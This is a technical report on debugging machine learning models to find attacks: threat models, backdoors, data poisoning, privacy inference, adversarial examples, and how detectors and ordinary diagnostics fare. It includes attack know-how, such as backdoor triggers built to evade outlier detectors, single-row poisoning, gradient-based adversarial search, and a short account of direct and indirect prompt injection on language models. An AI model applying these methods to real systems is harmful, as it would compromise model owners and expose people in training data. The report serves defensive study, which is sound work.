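# Debugging machine learning models to find security and privacy attacks

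## What is model debugging, and which attacks is it meant to find?

Model debugging is the practice of finding and correcting faults in a trained machine learning model's behaviour, in its training data or in the code that trained it. Most faults are accidents, such as mislabelled records or reliance on a pattern that holds only in the training data, but attackers cause others. An attacker with access to the training data can corrupt it, and one with access to the finished model can search for inputs that fool it. Even someone who can only query the model may recover private facts about the people whose records it was trained on. Developers use two kinds of debugging against such attackers. In white-hat debugging, they attack their own model to find its weaknesses before an outsider does. In forensic debugging, they examine a model, its data or its logs for signs of a past attack.

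### What a test score measures

Suppose a bank wants to predict which borrowers will repay. It gathers records of past loans, each with a label for whether the borrower repaid and values such as income and earlier payments. The model is a mathematical function that turns these values into a prediction, and its parameters are the function's adjustable numbers. A simple linear model may have a dozen parameters, while a large language model has billions.

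Training is the search for parameters that make the predictions fit the labels. A loss function puts a number on each misfit. One common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a probability of 0.9 for the correct outcome costs about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. With n records, inputs x, labels y and parameters θ, the training algorithm lowers the average

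L(θ) = (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

by changing the parameters in many small steps. Language models go through the same process, with the next word or word fragment of a text in the place of the label.

A large enough model can memorise its training records, so a low loss on them is little evidence that it will be accurate on new ones. Developers therefore hold some records back as a test set and measure accuracy on those. If the bank's test borrowers resemble its future borrowers, the test accuracy is a reasonable estimate of the model's accuracy in use.

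Validation accuracy is an average over ordinary inputs, but attackers choose their inputs. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a street sign classifier with a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger was a sticker, and the classifier labelled stop signs that had it as speed limit signs. A customer who outsourced the training and tested the network on their own validation images would have found state-of-the-art accuracy, because none of those images had the sticker. Even after Gu and colleagues retrained the sign detector for another task, the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average.

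Privacy leaks don't show up in the test score either, in their case because they don't change any predictions. A model can predict correctly for every borrower in the test set and still reveal who was in the training set.

The exception is attacks meant to ruin a model for everybody. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that standard accuracy measures usually expose this kind of sabotage because the damage is so large. By then, the developer has already paid for the training.

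### From software bugs to model bugs

Programmers debug ordinary software by tracing a wrong output to a line of code, but a trained model has no such line. *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (2016) explains that the program is now produced from data, so its bugs come from faults in the data. The phrase "model debugging" was in use before 2019, when researchers held a workshop dedicated to it at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences.

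Adebayo, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2019) organised the workshop *Debugging Machine Learning Models*, taking software engineering as their example. That field has debugging tools and formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification. Machine learning had no comparable infrastructure, even though companies and public bodies were already using models in hiring, bail, parole and lending. The organisers wanted to find and correct systematic mistakes before a model went into use. As far as they knew, no earlier workshop had brought the relevant researchers together. They invited work on interpretable models, formal verification, visualisation and human factors, and security and adversarial examples (inputs altered on purpose so that a model gets them wrong). They also asked how anyone can be sure that a debugging tool detects true errors, which matters for the rest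 of this report. For example, a tool that runs hundreds of checks will raise some alarms by chance.

Few of the day's talks were about security. The published programme (ICLR, 2019) includes talks on adversarial changes to data, discriminatory systems and the verification of neural networks, but none has poisoning, backdoors or privacy in its title. Cynthia Rudin of Duke University dissented from the focus on debugging in an invited opinion piece titled "Don't debug your black box, replace it".

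Researchers have not settled on a definition of a model bug. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) sorts bugs by whether the contamination enters through the data, the model or the inputs at test time. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021), a survey, notes that the word has several meanings in machine learning and uses it to mean contamination that leads to incorrect predictions or error-causing associations. *iNNspector* (2024), which presents a visual debugging tool, defines bugs in terms of errors in a model's architecture, behaviour or training data. These definitions easily cover a poisoned dataset or a backdoor, but they are a poor fit for a model that leaks its training data while still predicting correctly.

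The broader usage, which includes privacy, comes from practitioners. *Why you should care about debugging machine learning models* (Hall and Burt, 2019), written by a data scientist and a lawyer, lists security vulnerabilities and privacy harms among the things debugging should find, along with discrimination, opacity and the decay of a model over time. It argues that the usual assessments, such as cross-validation (repeated testing on different held-back portions of the data), miss much of what can go wrong once a model is part of a large public-facing system. Its proposed remedy includes security audits, in which an organisation adds the known attacks on models to the white-hat exercises it already runs.

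Patrick Hall had made the security case at more length in O'Reilly's *Proposals for model vulnerability and security*, which recommends "white-hat and forensic model debugging" by name. Hall called the aim a brainstorm, described the defences as tentative and wrote "I'm no security expert". The article covered only traditional predictive models, linear or tree-based, trained on fixed tables of data of the kind a bank or insurer keeps. It matched attacks that security researchers had described with diagnostics that data scientists already used for other purposes. Hall reported no experiments and did not try to provide evidence that those diagnostics expose attacks.

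Hall listed six attacks, some of which now have different names. The "watermark attack" is a backdoor. In Hall's example, an insider changes the production code so that an absurd combination of values, an age of 0 and 99 years at the same address, produces a favourable decision. "Inversion by surrogate models" is mostly what researchers now call model extraction, in which the attacker trains a second model, the surrogate, to imitate the first from its inputs and outputs. Data poisoning, membership inference and adversarial examples have kept their names. In the sixth attack, impersonation, the attacker copies the details of a person who gets favourable decisions from the model.

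### Threat models

A developer who claims that a model is secure has to say against whom. Security researchers call this statement a threat model. It specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and access, and when the attack takes place. The NIST taxonomy of March 2025 provides the fullest common vocabulary for threat models. It is voluntary guidance and covers only deliberate attacks, not the accidental flaws that are the subject of much of the debugging literature. NIST planned to revise it every year, but the March 2025 edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, was still current in December 2026.

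The first way to classify attacks is by the attacker's goal. An integrity attack makes the model produce the outputs the attacker wants, such as approval of a loan that should have been refused. An availability attack stops other people from getting timely and reliable service, either by ruining the model's accuracy or by sending inputs that consume huge amounts of computation. A confidentiality attack extracts information. Vassilev and colleagues call this a "privacy" attack, whether the information is about people in the training data or about the model's own parameters. For generative models, they add a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker tries to get around the owner's restrictions on outputs.

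Older texts sometimes classify attacks differently. Hall counted a poisoned model that denies loans to a particular group as a failure of availability, since those people lose the service. Under NIST's definitions, it looks more like a violation of integrity, because the model makes the predictions the attacker chose.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. A black-box attacker can send queries and read the answers, but has little or no other information. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. Grey-box attackers fall in between; they may know the architecture but not the parameters, or hold data similar to the training data. White-box attacks assume a great deal, and researchers study them mainly to learn how a system holds up in the worst case. In the strictest version, an adaptive attacker also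 knows which detection method the developer uses and designs the attack to evade it. Tests that leave out such an attacker are easier for a detector to pass.

Developers who debug their own model have white-box access, so they can test it against stronger attackers than it is likely to face. A company that downloads someone else's model may have every parameter but no way to inspect the training data, which rules out half the forensic methods.

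An attacker's capabilities are separate from the attacker's knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues list control over training data, model parameters, test-time inputs and source code, along with query access. They treat control over labels separately. In many real settings an attacker can submit examples but someone else labels them, as when a security company receives suspicious files from the public and decides which are malicious.

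Timing follows from this. Attacks during training act on the data, the labels, the parameters or the code. Attacks during use act through the inputs to a finished model. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control at both stages, since the attacker must plant the behaviour and later present the trigger. (An attacker who controls the training code can plant it without touching the data.)

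Generative models are also open to another family of attacks. Applications built on language models put instructions and data into the same stream of text, so attackers can write instructions where the application expects data. In a direct attack, the user writes these instructions, often to get past the model's refusals. In an indirect attack, a third party hides them in a web page or document that the model later processes. Attackers can find some of these texts with the same kind of automated search that produces adversarial examples for image classifiers.

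### The attack classes side by side

The table applies this vocabulary to seven classes of attack. A canary is a record that the developer inserts into the training data to measure its leakage. A reference model, called a shadow model in older papers, is one that the tester trains to show what normal behaviour looks like.

| Attack class | Definition | Access needed | Trace left | Kind of tool that looks for it |
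|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | An input altered on purpose so that the model gets it wrong | Control of an input, plus queries or parameters to guide the search | None in the model; odd inputs in the logs | White-hat search for such inputs; anomaly detection |
| Data poisoning | Added or changed training data that makes the trained model misbehave | Part of the training data, with or without its labels | The bad records; lower accuracy overall, or errors on a few targets | Data cleaning; tracing a bad prediction back to training records |
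| Backdoors | Hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger | Training data, parameters or code, and later an input | Altered parameters or code; poisoned records if the attacker went through the data | Trigger inversion (a search for the trigger); inspection of the model's internal activity |
| Membership inference | Working out whether a given record was in the training data | Queries; for stronger attacks, similar data | None in the model; queries in the logs | White-hat attacks with reference models; privacy audits |
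| Data extraction and model inversion | Recovery of training records, or of a typical likeness of a class | Queries; for some attacks, parameters | None in the model; logged outputs that match training data | Canaries; comparison of outputs with the training data |
| Property inference | Estimating a fact about the training data as a whole | Queries; for stronger attacks, similar data or parameters | None in the model; ordinary-looking queries | White-hat estimates of the same fact |
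| Model extraction | Copying a model's behaviour or parameters through many queries | Queries | None in the model; unusual volume or pattern of queries | Query monitoring; white-hat surrogate models |

The fourth column matters most for choosing between white-hat and forensic work. Poisoning and backdoors change the data, the code or the model, so an investigator can examine what was changed. The other five attacks leave the model unchanged. For example, if someone uses a few hundred queries to work out that a patient's record was in a hospital's training data, the only evidence is in the query logs, if the hospital kept them, and the queries may look like anyone else's. Developers do better to measure a model's weakness to these attacks in advance.

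One class of attack can also help an attacker carry out another. Vassilev and colleagues point out that model extraction is often a step towards another attack, because an attacker who has copied a model can study the copy with white-box methods. Membership inference is likewise used in data extraction, to separate real training records from plausible but invented ones.

### Property inference

Property inference targets information about a dataset as a whole, whereas most privacy research concerns individuals. The attacker wants a number such as the share of women among a hospital's patients, or the share with HIV. If P(x) is 1 when record x has the property and 0 when it does not, the target is the ratio r = (1/n) Σ P(xᵢ). The attack does not reveal any single patient's secret, but the hospital may have good reasons to keep r private.

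Ateniese, Felici and colleagues introduced the attack in *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (2013). They trained a classifier that took other classifiers as input and output a fact about their training sets, and they suggested that attackers would likely be after trade secrets. Later researchers formalized the attack as a game in which a challenger trains a model on one of two datasets that differ in the share of records with some attribute, and the attacker has to determine which dataset was used.

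It is hard to say whether this is an attack at all. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, observe that a statistical model is meant to capture statistical properties of its data, so a leak is hard to distinguish from the model working as intended. They propose measuring the leak by comparison with an attacker who receives sample records directly. For example, someone who sees 100 random records from a population that is half female can estimate that share with a standard error of 5 percentage points, so a model that allows an equally precise estimate leaks about as much as 100 records would. This measure doesn't settle which properties an owner is entitled to hide, so in practice the owner has to decide. A company might choose to hide its customers' income, for instance, because it has little to do with answering their questions well.

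Language models can reveal overall properties of their training data, such as the share of patients who are female. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) took three open models and fine-tuned them (trained them further on specialised data) on conversations between patients and doctors, with the share of female patients set at 30, 50 or 70%. They then prompted the models with generic openings such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question" and collected 2,000 continuations for each of three prompts. Another language model labelled the sex of each invented patient, and they averaged the results to estimate the share of women. For Llama-3, one of the three models, the estimates were within about 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points of the true share when fine-tuning had covered the whole conversation. Asking that model directly for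 the percentage of women gave errors of 16 to 18 points when the true share was 30 or 70%.

The attack's accuracy depends on how the developer trained the model. When the fine-tuning covered only the doctor's answers, the error on Llama-3 rose to almost 24 points at a true share of 30%. The patient's sex mostly shows in the patient's own words, which this version of the model had not learned to imitate, so the patients it invented reflected the original model's tendencies instead. An attacker with similar conversations to train on could reduce this error. Huang and colleagues trained several dozen reference models at known ratios, counted how often words such as "ovaries" appeared in their output, and fitted a second model to predict the ratio from the counts. This brought the error down to between 7 and 11 points. The attack also estimates some properties more accurately than others. On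 Llama-3 trained on whole conversations, the estimate for mental disorders (5.1% of a larger set of conversations) was off by 0.6 points, while the estimate for childbirth (10.6%) was off by 4.6.

Differential privacy, the standard protection for individuals, does not help much against property inference. It mathematically limits how much one record can change what a computation reveals, but a ratio over thousands of records hardly depends on any one of them. Vassilev and colleagues cite several papers in which differential privacy failed to stop property inference. A developer can rebalance the data before training, but this means discarding records and does not protect a model already in service.

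Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, tried a repair after training. They sampled the fine-tuned model's output and rewarded answers that moved the apparent share of women towards 50%. With the older Llama-1 model and whole-conversation training, the simple attack's average error rose from 3.5 points to 13.6 or 17.4, depending on the reward method, with no loss of quality in the medical answers. Always guessing 50% would give an error of about 13, so this attack was now no better than guessing. The word-count attack's error rose from 3.3 points to between 7 and 8, which is still clearly better than guessing, because the repair changed how many women appeared in the output without fully changing the words around them. The repair also works only for properties that the owner thought to protect, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that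 it could hide things that should be visible, such as a demographic bias in the training data.

A developer can easily run the white-hat version of this test by comparing the true ratio, which they already know, with the ratio estimated from the model's outputs. On Llama-3, 500 generated samples were enough to bring the estimate's error under 2 points.

### How to score a detector

Property inference produces an estimate, so the natural way to evaluate it is to measure the error. Most of the other tools in the table produce a suspicion score and have to sort cases into two groups: poisoned or clean records, members or non-members of a training set, backdoored or clean models.

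A detector might give each of eight models a score between 0 and 1. Four of the models have backdoors and score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4. The four clean models score 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the user flags every model that scores above 0.55, the detector catches three of the four backdoored models, a true positive rate of 75%. It also wrongly flags one of the four clean models, a false positive rate of 25%. At a threshold of 0.35, the detector catches all four backdoored models but wrongly flags two clean ones, which raises the false positive rate to 50%.

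Both rates change with the threshold, so researchers often plot one against the other across all possible thresholds. This plot is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the AUC. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The four backdoored and four clean models form 16 such pairs. The backdoored models at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 each score higher than all four clean ones, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two. That makes 14 of 16 pairs, an AUC of 0.875.

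When few models have backdoors, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its false positive rate is low. For example, in a public library of 10,000 models, of which 10 have backdoors, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag 9 of the backdoored models and about 100 of the others. Roughly eleven of every twelve alarms would be false.

AUC can also conceal a serious leak. Suppose a membership test identifies 10 out of 1,000 training records with certainty and does no better than chance on the other 990. Its AUC is 0.505, almost the same as guessing, even though it reveals that ten people's records were in the training data. Measuring the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate would have caught the leak, because the test identifies 1% of members with no false positives.

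## Can ordinary diagnostics expose an attack?

Banks and insurers already check their models for errors, unfair treatment and shifts in the kind of customer who applies. If the same checks also exposed attacks, security would cost them little extra. Hall's O'Reilly article proposed using the checks this way. O'Reilly's *Security for Machine Learning*, a book chapter on the same subject, begins its list of threats with insiders who manipulate the training data or software.

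### An invented loan fraud

Suppose a bank has a file of 10,000 past loans. The borrowers are 500 insiders (the bank's employees and contractors) and 9,500 other customers. One in ten borrowers in each group defaulted, or 50 insiders and 950 others. An employee with access to the file changes 40 of the 50 insider defaults to "repaid". The bank then trains a model on the file, with the borrower's employer as one of the inputs.

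Suppose a model trained on the unaltered file would catch 60% of the defaults in each group and wrongly flag another 2% of borrowers. Its accuracy would be 94%. In the altered file, only 10 of the 500 insiders have a default on record, so a model trained on it predicts repayment for all of them. Its predictions for everyone else match the first model's.

| Accuracy | 9,500 others | 500 insiders | All 10,000 |
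|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model, true outcomes | 94% | 94% | 94.0% |
| Poisoned model, true outcomes | 94% | 90% | 93.8% |
| Poisoned model, altered labels | 94% | 98% | 94.2% |

The fraud lowers the model's real accuracy by 0.2 points. The bank can't see this drop because it has only the altered labels, and accuracy measured against them rises by 0.2 points. Cross-validation doesn't help, since the held-back records come from the same file.

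The simplest useful check is what Hall calls "self-reflection". The bank scores its own employees, consultants and contractors and looks for unusually good predictions. Here the model flags 8% of the other borrowers as likely defaulters but none of the 500 insiders. At the same rate, it would have flagged about 40 of them. Chance can't explain that gap, but there could be an innocent reason, such as the bank deducting loan repayments from its employees' salaries.

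Disparate impact analysis compares how often a model gives different groups a favourable decision. Many banks already do this to comply with fair-lending rules. A common rule of thumb, borrowed from US employment law, treats a ratio of approval rates below 0.8 as a warning. In the example, the model would approve 92% of ordinary customers and all insiders, a ratio of 0.92, so the bank would pass. The analysis also usually compares groups by sex, race or age, not by employer. This makes it better suited to detecting the opposite attack, in which someone poisons the data to deny loans to a particular group.

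In residual analysis, analysts search for records, or groups of records, with a large gap between the prediction and the recorded outcome. Suppose the poisoned model gives every insider a 2% chance of default, which matches the altered file. For one of the 40 relabelled borrowers, the loss is −ln(0.98), or about 0.02, against the altered label, and −ln(0.02), or about 3.9, against the true outcome. The fraudulent records are therefore among the best-fitting in the file, and an analyst looking for large gaps would miss all 40.

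To find them, the bank needs outcomes from a record the insider could not alter, such as the payment ledger. The model misses all 50 insider defaults in that record but only 40% of the others. Checking a random 50 of the 490 insiders marked as repaid gives the bank about a 99% chance of finding at least one false label, compared with about 20% for a random 50 of all 9,040 borrowers marked as repaid. The self-scoring is useful because it shows the bank where to check.

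In experiments on images, detecting an attack depended heavily on having a trusted reference model. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied an attack that plants a backdoor by changing 3% of the labels in a set of 50,000 images. They scored each image by the share of its 20 nearest neighbours that had a different label. When they measured nearness with the internal features of a model trained on the altered labels, the score was little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.546 in one test. With features from a public model not trained on those labels, the AUC reached 0.967. The poisoned model had learned to place the mislabelled images near others with the same false label.

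### Poisoned groups in real data

Attacks like the invented one also work on real records. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) attacked a small neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They added mislabelled records that resembled one group of people. In the worst case, about 48 such records cut the model's accuracy on that group by 66.7 percentage points. At a lower rate of poisoning, attacks on the five worst-hit groups lowered accuracy for everyone else by an average of only 1.4 points.

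An audit by demographic group would reveal some of the damage if the auditor had trustworthy labels. For Black women whose education ended with high school, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. But Jagielski and colleagues did more harm when they used a clustering algorithm to choose groups by similarity. In the five worst cases, accuracy fell by an average of 36.7 points for these clusters, compared with 19.5 points for groups defined by education, race and sex. An auditor who compares only legally protected groups would not check those clusters. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023), a follow-up on the same census data, found that groups differ widely in how easily an attacker can harm them, so good results for a few groups are weak evidence about the rest.

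These experiments measured attacks rather than audits, and no published study seems to have measured how often residual analysis, disparate impact analysis or self-scoring catches a deliberate attack on a credit or insurance model, or how many false alarms these methods raise. The argument for using them is based on reasoning like that in the loan example.

### Comparison with a benchmark model

A benchmark model is a simple, transparent model that the bank trusts and runs alongside its complex one. Hall recommends comparing the two on every new application. If they differ too much, the bank uses the benchmark's prediction or passes the application to a person, and records the incident. This could reveal poisoning, a backdoor or an adversarial example, since each pushes the complex model away from a sensible prediction. It works only if the attacker has not affected the benchmark too. In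 the loan example, a benchmark trained on the altered file would probably be just as lenient towards insiders.

*Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) provides some indirect evidence by testing a simple attack on 30 public datasets. The attacker picks one row whose prediction should change and adds an exact copy of it, with the wrong label, to a training set of at most 2,400 rows. When the model's original prediction was correct, a single copy flipped it 98.7% of the time for a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees), 52% for CatBoost (a popular method that adds up many small trees), and 1.8% for logistic regression (which computes a weighted sum of the inputs).

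A bank that ran a logistic regression alongside its random forest would therefore have seen the two models disagree on most of the attacked rows, even though both had trained on the poisoned data. They would also have disagreed on many unattacked rows, because the models make different mistakes. Alparslan did not combine them into a detector, so the number of false alarms this comparison would produce is unknown.

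The random forest looks much safer when researchers measure only overall accuracy. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports experiments that flipped 5 to 20% of the labels in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The forest never lost more than 0.75 points of accuracy, while logistic regression lost 7 points at the highest rate. This is probably compatible with the finding that the forest is easiest to attack one row at a time. Its trees split the data into ever smaller groups, so a wrong label mostly affects predictions for very similar rows. Logistic regression fits one set of weights to all the data, so one wrong label has little effect but thousands shift every prediction. If so, a stable accuracy score is least reassuring for models like the forest.

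### Checks on individual rows

Data constraints are rules that reject impossible values or combinations, such as an age of 0 with 99 years at one address. Anomaly detection looks for rows that are unusual in ways nobody wrote a rule for. Hall suggests using an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress ordinary rows and rebuild them. A row it rebuilds badly is unlike the ones it learned from. Both checks could expose a backdoor's trigger, either in the training data or when the attacker uses it.

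How well ordinary diagnostics expose a backdoor depends on its trigger. One backdoor in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) sets the chosen columns to ten standard deviations above their average, which a simple range check would catch. Others raise the values by as little as a quarter of a standard deviation, well within the normal variation between customers.

Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, built a trigger that keeps every value within its column's minimum and maximum. They converted categories such as occupation into numbers, searched for a shift that moved rows towards the label they wanted, and clipped any value outside the range. When 2% of the training rows in a census dataset contained this trigger, four kinds of model gave the attacker's label to more than 93% of triggered inputs.

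They then ran two popular outlier detectors on the poisoned data. An isolation forest, which flags rows that a few random splits can separate from the rest, flagged 520 clean rows and missed all 520 poisoned ones. DBSCAN, which flags rows outside dense clusters, caught 94 of the 520 poisoned rows but also flagged 14,204 of the 25,528 clean ones, so it was about three times as likely to flag a clean row as a poisoned one. Tajalli and colleagues also submitted poisoned tables to Google's commercial AutoML service, which trained the backdoored models without warning about the data. Rules about combinations of columns might still catch some poisoned rows, because the attack only keeps each separate value within its range.

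Activation analysis examines which parts of a model an input uses, such as neurons in a network or leaves in a decision tree (the end points of paths through the tree). Hall's version monitors traffic. If a leaf held 0.1% of the training data but receives 75% of an hour's applications, many people may be using the same trick. An advertising campaign aimed at students could produce a similar pattern, so the bank would have to check who had applied.

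Devos, Meert and Davis (2022), in *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, turned the idea into a score for single inputs. An input reaches one leaf in each tree, so the list of leaves describes how the model processed it. Most possible lists never occur in training. For instance, eight small trees trained on about 20,600 records of Californian housing allow 385,214 combinations. The score compares a new input x with correctly classified training records x′ that have the same predicted label:

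score(x) = the smallest number of trees in which x and some x′ reach different leaves

In a model of 100 trees, if the closest such record shares 70 leaves with the new applicant, the score is 30. For each test, Devos and colleagues altered up to 500 inputs so that the model misclassified them, then mixed them with ordinary inputs. Across eight datasets and three kinds of tree model, their score separated the two groups better overall than four alternatives. Two general anomaly detectors, isolation forest and local outlier factor, did poorly in most tests. Checking for uncertain predictions worked when the alterations were as small as possible. With larger alterations, it did worse than guessing on one dataset, because the model assigned higher confidence to the altered inputs than to the ordinary ones.

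This is the best evidence that one of Hall's diagnostics can catch deliberate attacks on ordinary tabular models. But the attacker in these tests did not try to keep the score low. Devos and colleagues accept that the method may inspire new attacks and that choosing an alarm threshold may be difficult in practice.

Screening for duplicates is meant to catch impersonation. The bank counts near-identical applications in a given period and sends suspicious ones to a person. Hall also recommends recording any query that closely matches a row used to develop the model, since it could be part of a membership inference attack.

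Alparslan tested a similar comparison against poisoning. Before each prediction, the check looks for a labelled row with exactly the same values as the query. It found every poisoned copy, and on clean data it raised an alarm for 2% of queries on average. Most datasets had no false alarms or hardly any, but two had rates of 19% and 29%. An attacker could get past the check by changing one value slightly. A looser definition of a duplicate would catch more of these near-copies but also raise more false alarms.

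Alparslan's study mainly concerns tabular foundation models, a newer type of model that predicts from labelled rows supplied with the query, without training on them first. One false copy flipped 53% of the correct predictions of one such model and 65% of another's, while the AUC on other rows changed by at most 0.001 on average. If the model reads from a live database, the attacker can delete the copy after the prediction. The operator therefore has to check for duplicates before every prediction, and log the rows used for each one so that it can be investigated later.

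### Model assertions

All these diagnostics look for something unusual. Model assertions test for something that should never happen. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) defines them as functions that take a model's inputs and outputs and return a score for how serious an error appears to be, with zero for no alarm. One example counts the objects that a self-driving car's laser sensor detects but its camera misses.

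A bank could write an assertion that changes only the employer on an application and raises an alarm if the predicted chance of default moves by more than five percentage points. In the loan example, that chance would fall from about 10% for an average customer to 2% for an insider. Sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs to see how the prediction changes, could find the same fault even if no one suspected the employer field.

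Kang and colleagues tested six assertions on television news, traffic video, driving data and heart recordings. They checked 50 randomly chosen alarms from each assertion, and 88 to 100% pointed to a real model error. Each assertion took at most 60 lines of code. Some of the errors were among the model's most confident predictions, so a monitor that looks for uncertainty would have missed them. Assertions can also check labels supplied by people, as the bank would need to do if someone had tampered with its file.

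The high percentages show that the alarms were usually right, but not that the assertions caught most of the errors. All the errors were ordinary failures, such as a car that disappears from a video for one frame. Kang and colleagues say that assertions could also apply to tabular data, but they did not test assertions on such data or against an attacker. An attacker who knew the bank's rules could design an attack that breaks none of them.

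### Debug the model or replace it?

Cynthia Rudin told the 2019 workshop to replace black boxes instead of debugging them. Her paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives the full argument. It distinguishes an interpretable model, whose calculation a person can follow, from a black box that is explained afterwards, usually by a kind of surrogate model. A surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong for one case in ten, and one that always agreed would make the black box unnecessary. With a surrogate, anyone looking for a fault has to troubleshoot two models instead of one.

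Rudin also denies that interpretability has to reduce accuracy. When the data consist of meaningful columns, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped the team correct the data, which significantly improved the predictions. Rudin's other main example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 inputs, yet Rudin reports that three rules based on age and past crimes are equally accurate. If people mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all COMPAS questionnaires will contain an error. The inputs are also a security risk because a person could falsify any of them. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same case and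 suggests that high-stakes decisions probably never require a black box.

Defenders of complex models can cite Alparslan's results on accuracy. Without any attack, logistic regression had a mean AUC of 0.885 over the 30 datasets, against 0.930 for CatBoost and 0.962 for the better of the two foundation models. But the comparison is not a fair test of Rudin's claim, because Alparslan chose datasets on which the foundation models did well and ran every model at its default settings, without the repeated work on the data that Rudin considers essential. Even so, logistic regression beat CatBoost on several datasets, including one where its AUC was 0.949 against CatBoost's 0.546.

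A more practical objection is that many organisations can't replace the model they use. Rudin concedes that companies make money from secret models and sees policy as the only way round this. A court or bank that buys predictions from such a company can still test them. Hall takes a middle position and recommends interpretable models because they are easier to debug, with one as a benchmark if the main model is complex. Rudin's argument casts doubt on that compromise, because a bank that trusts the simple model enough to fall back on it could use it for every applicant.

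Transparency helps attackers as well as defenders. An applicant who can read the model's rules knows what to falsify. But Hall argues that secrecy is poor protection, because a determined attacker may eventually learn more about a complex system than its owners know.

In the loan example, an interpretable model would make the first step of the investigation much easier. An auditor reading a logistic regression would see a large weight in favour of people who work for the bank, without having to think of scoring the staff separately. But the weight would accurately reflect the training labels, and the auditor would still need the payment ledger to discover that those labels were false.

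## Can a developer find the inputs that fool a model before an attacker does?

The diagnostics in the last section depend on something odd turning up in the data or the traffic. A developer can also search for adversarial examples before the model goes into use. Unlike a backdoor's trigger, which someone has to plant, an adversarial example exploits a weakness that the model acquired by accident. A model can therefore have adversarial examples even if its data are clean and its developers are honest.

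### A small change in the worst direction

The search starts from an input x with correct label y and looks for the change δ that does the most damage:

maximise loss(f(x + δ; θ), y), with |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every feature j

Unlike in training, the parameters θ stay fixed and the input changes, by at most ε in each feature. (Differential privacy uses the same letter for something else.)

Suppose a bank scores applicants with a linear model, where income and debt run from 0 to 1 and a score above zero means approval:

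s = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 0.4

An applicant who would default has an income of 0.5 and a debt of 0.6. The score is −0.4, so the model rightly refuses. If ε is 0.1, the worst change raises income by 0.1 and lowers debt by 0.1. This adds 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5 to the score, raising it to 0.1, so the model approves. In a logistic regression, the predicted chance of repayment would rise from 40% to 52.5% and the loss from 0.51 to 0.74.

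The gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each feature, which gives the direction of the change. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed changing every feature by ε in a single step, up or down according to the sign of its slope. This is exactly the worst change of that size for a linear model, but only an approximation for a neural network, because the network's slopes vary as the input changes.

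The damage grows with the number of features. With 100 features and weights of 2.5, the worst change of 0.1 per feature moves the score by 25, while random changes of the same size typically move it by about 2.5, so random noise is a poor test. In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of images altered to fool it.

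Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this because it found that networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The formula is useful for finding failures whether or not Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation is right.

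### Sensitivity analysis

The simplest search for tabular models is sensitivity analysis, in which analysts often vary one input at a time. In the example, raising income alone brings the score to −0.2, and lowering debt alone brings it to −0.1. Neither changes the decision, so the analyst would call the decision stable and miss the combination that flips it. Trying every combination soon becomes impossible, since 20 fields with ten values each give 10²⁰ combinations.

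Decision trees have no useful gradient because their predictions change in steps, so a developer can use black-box searches, which don't need one. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box searches often succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

A flipped decision shows that the model treats two records differently, and anyone can confirm it by running the model on both. Whether it amounts to an attack depends on which fields changed. An applicant can misstate their income but may be unable to alter a credit bureau's record of their debt. Vassilev and colleagues note that methods designed for images often produce impossible records when researchers apply them to security data such as network traffic. The bank therefore has to hold constant the fields that an applicant can't influence and keep related fields consistent. Some flips are also correct, since a person with less debt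 is a better risk. In those cases the analysis shows how much an applicant would have to lie to change the decision.

### Gradient-based testing

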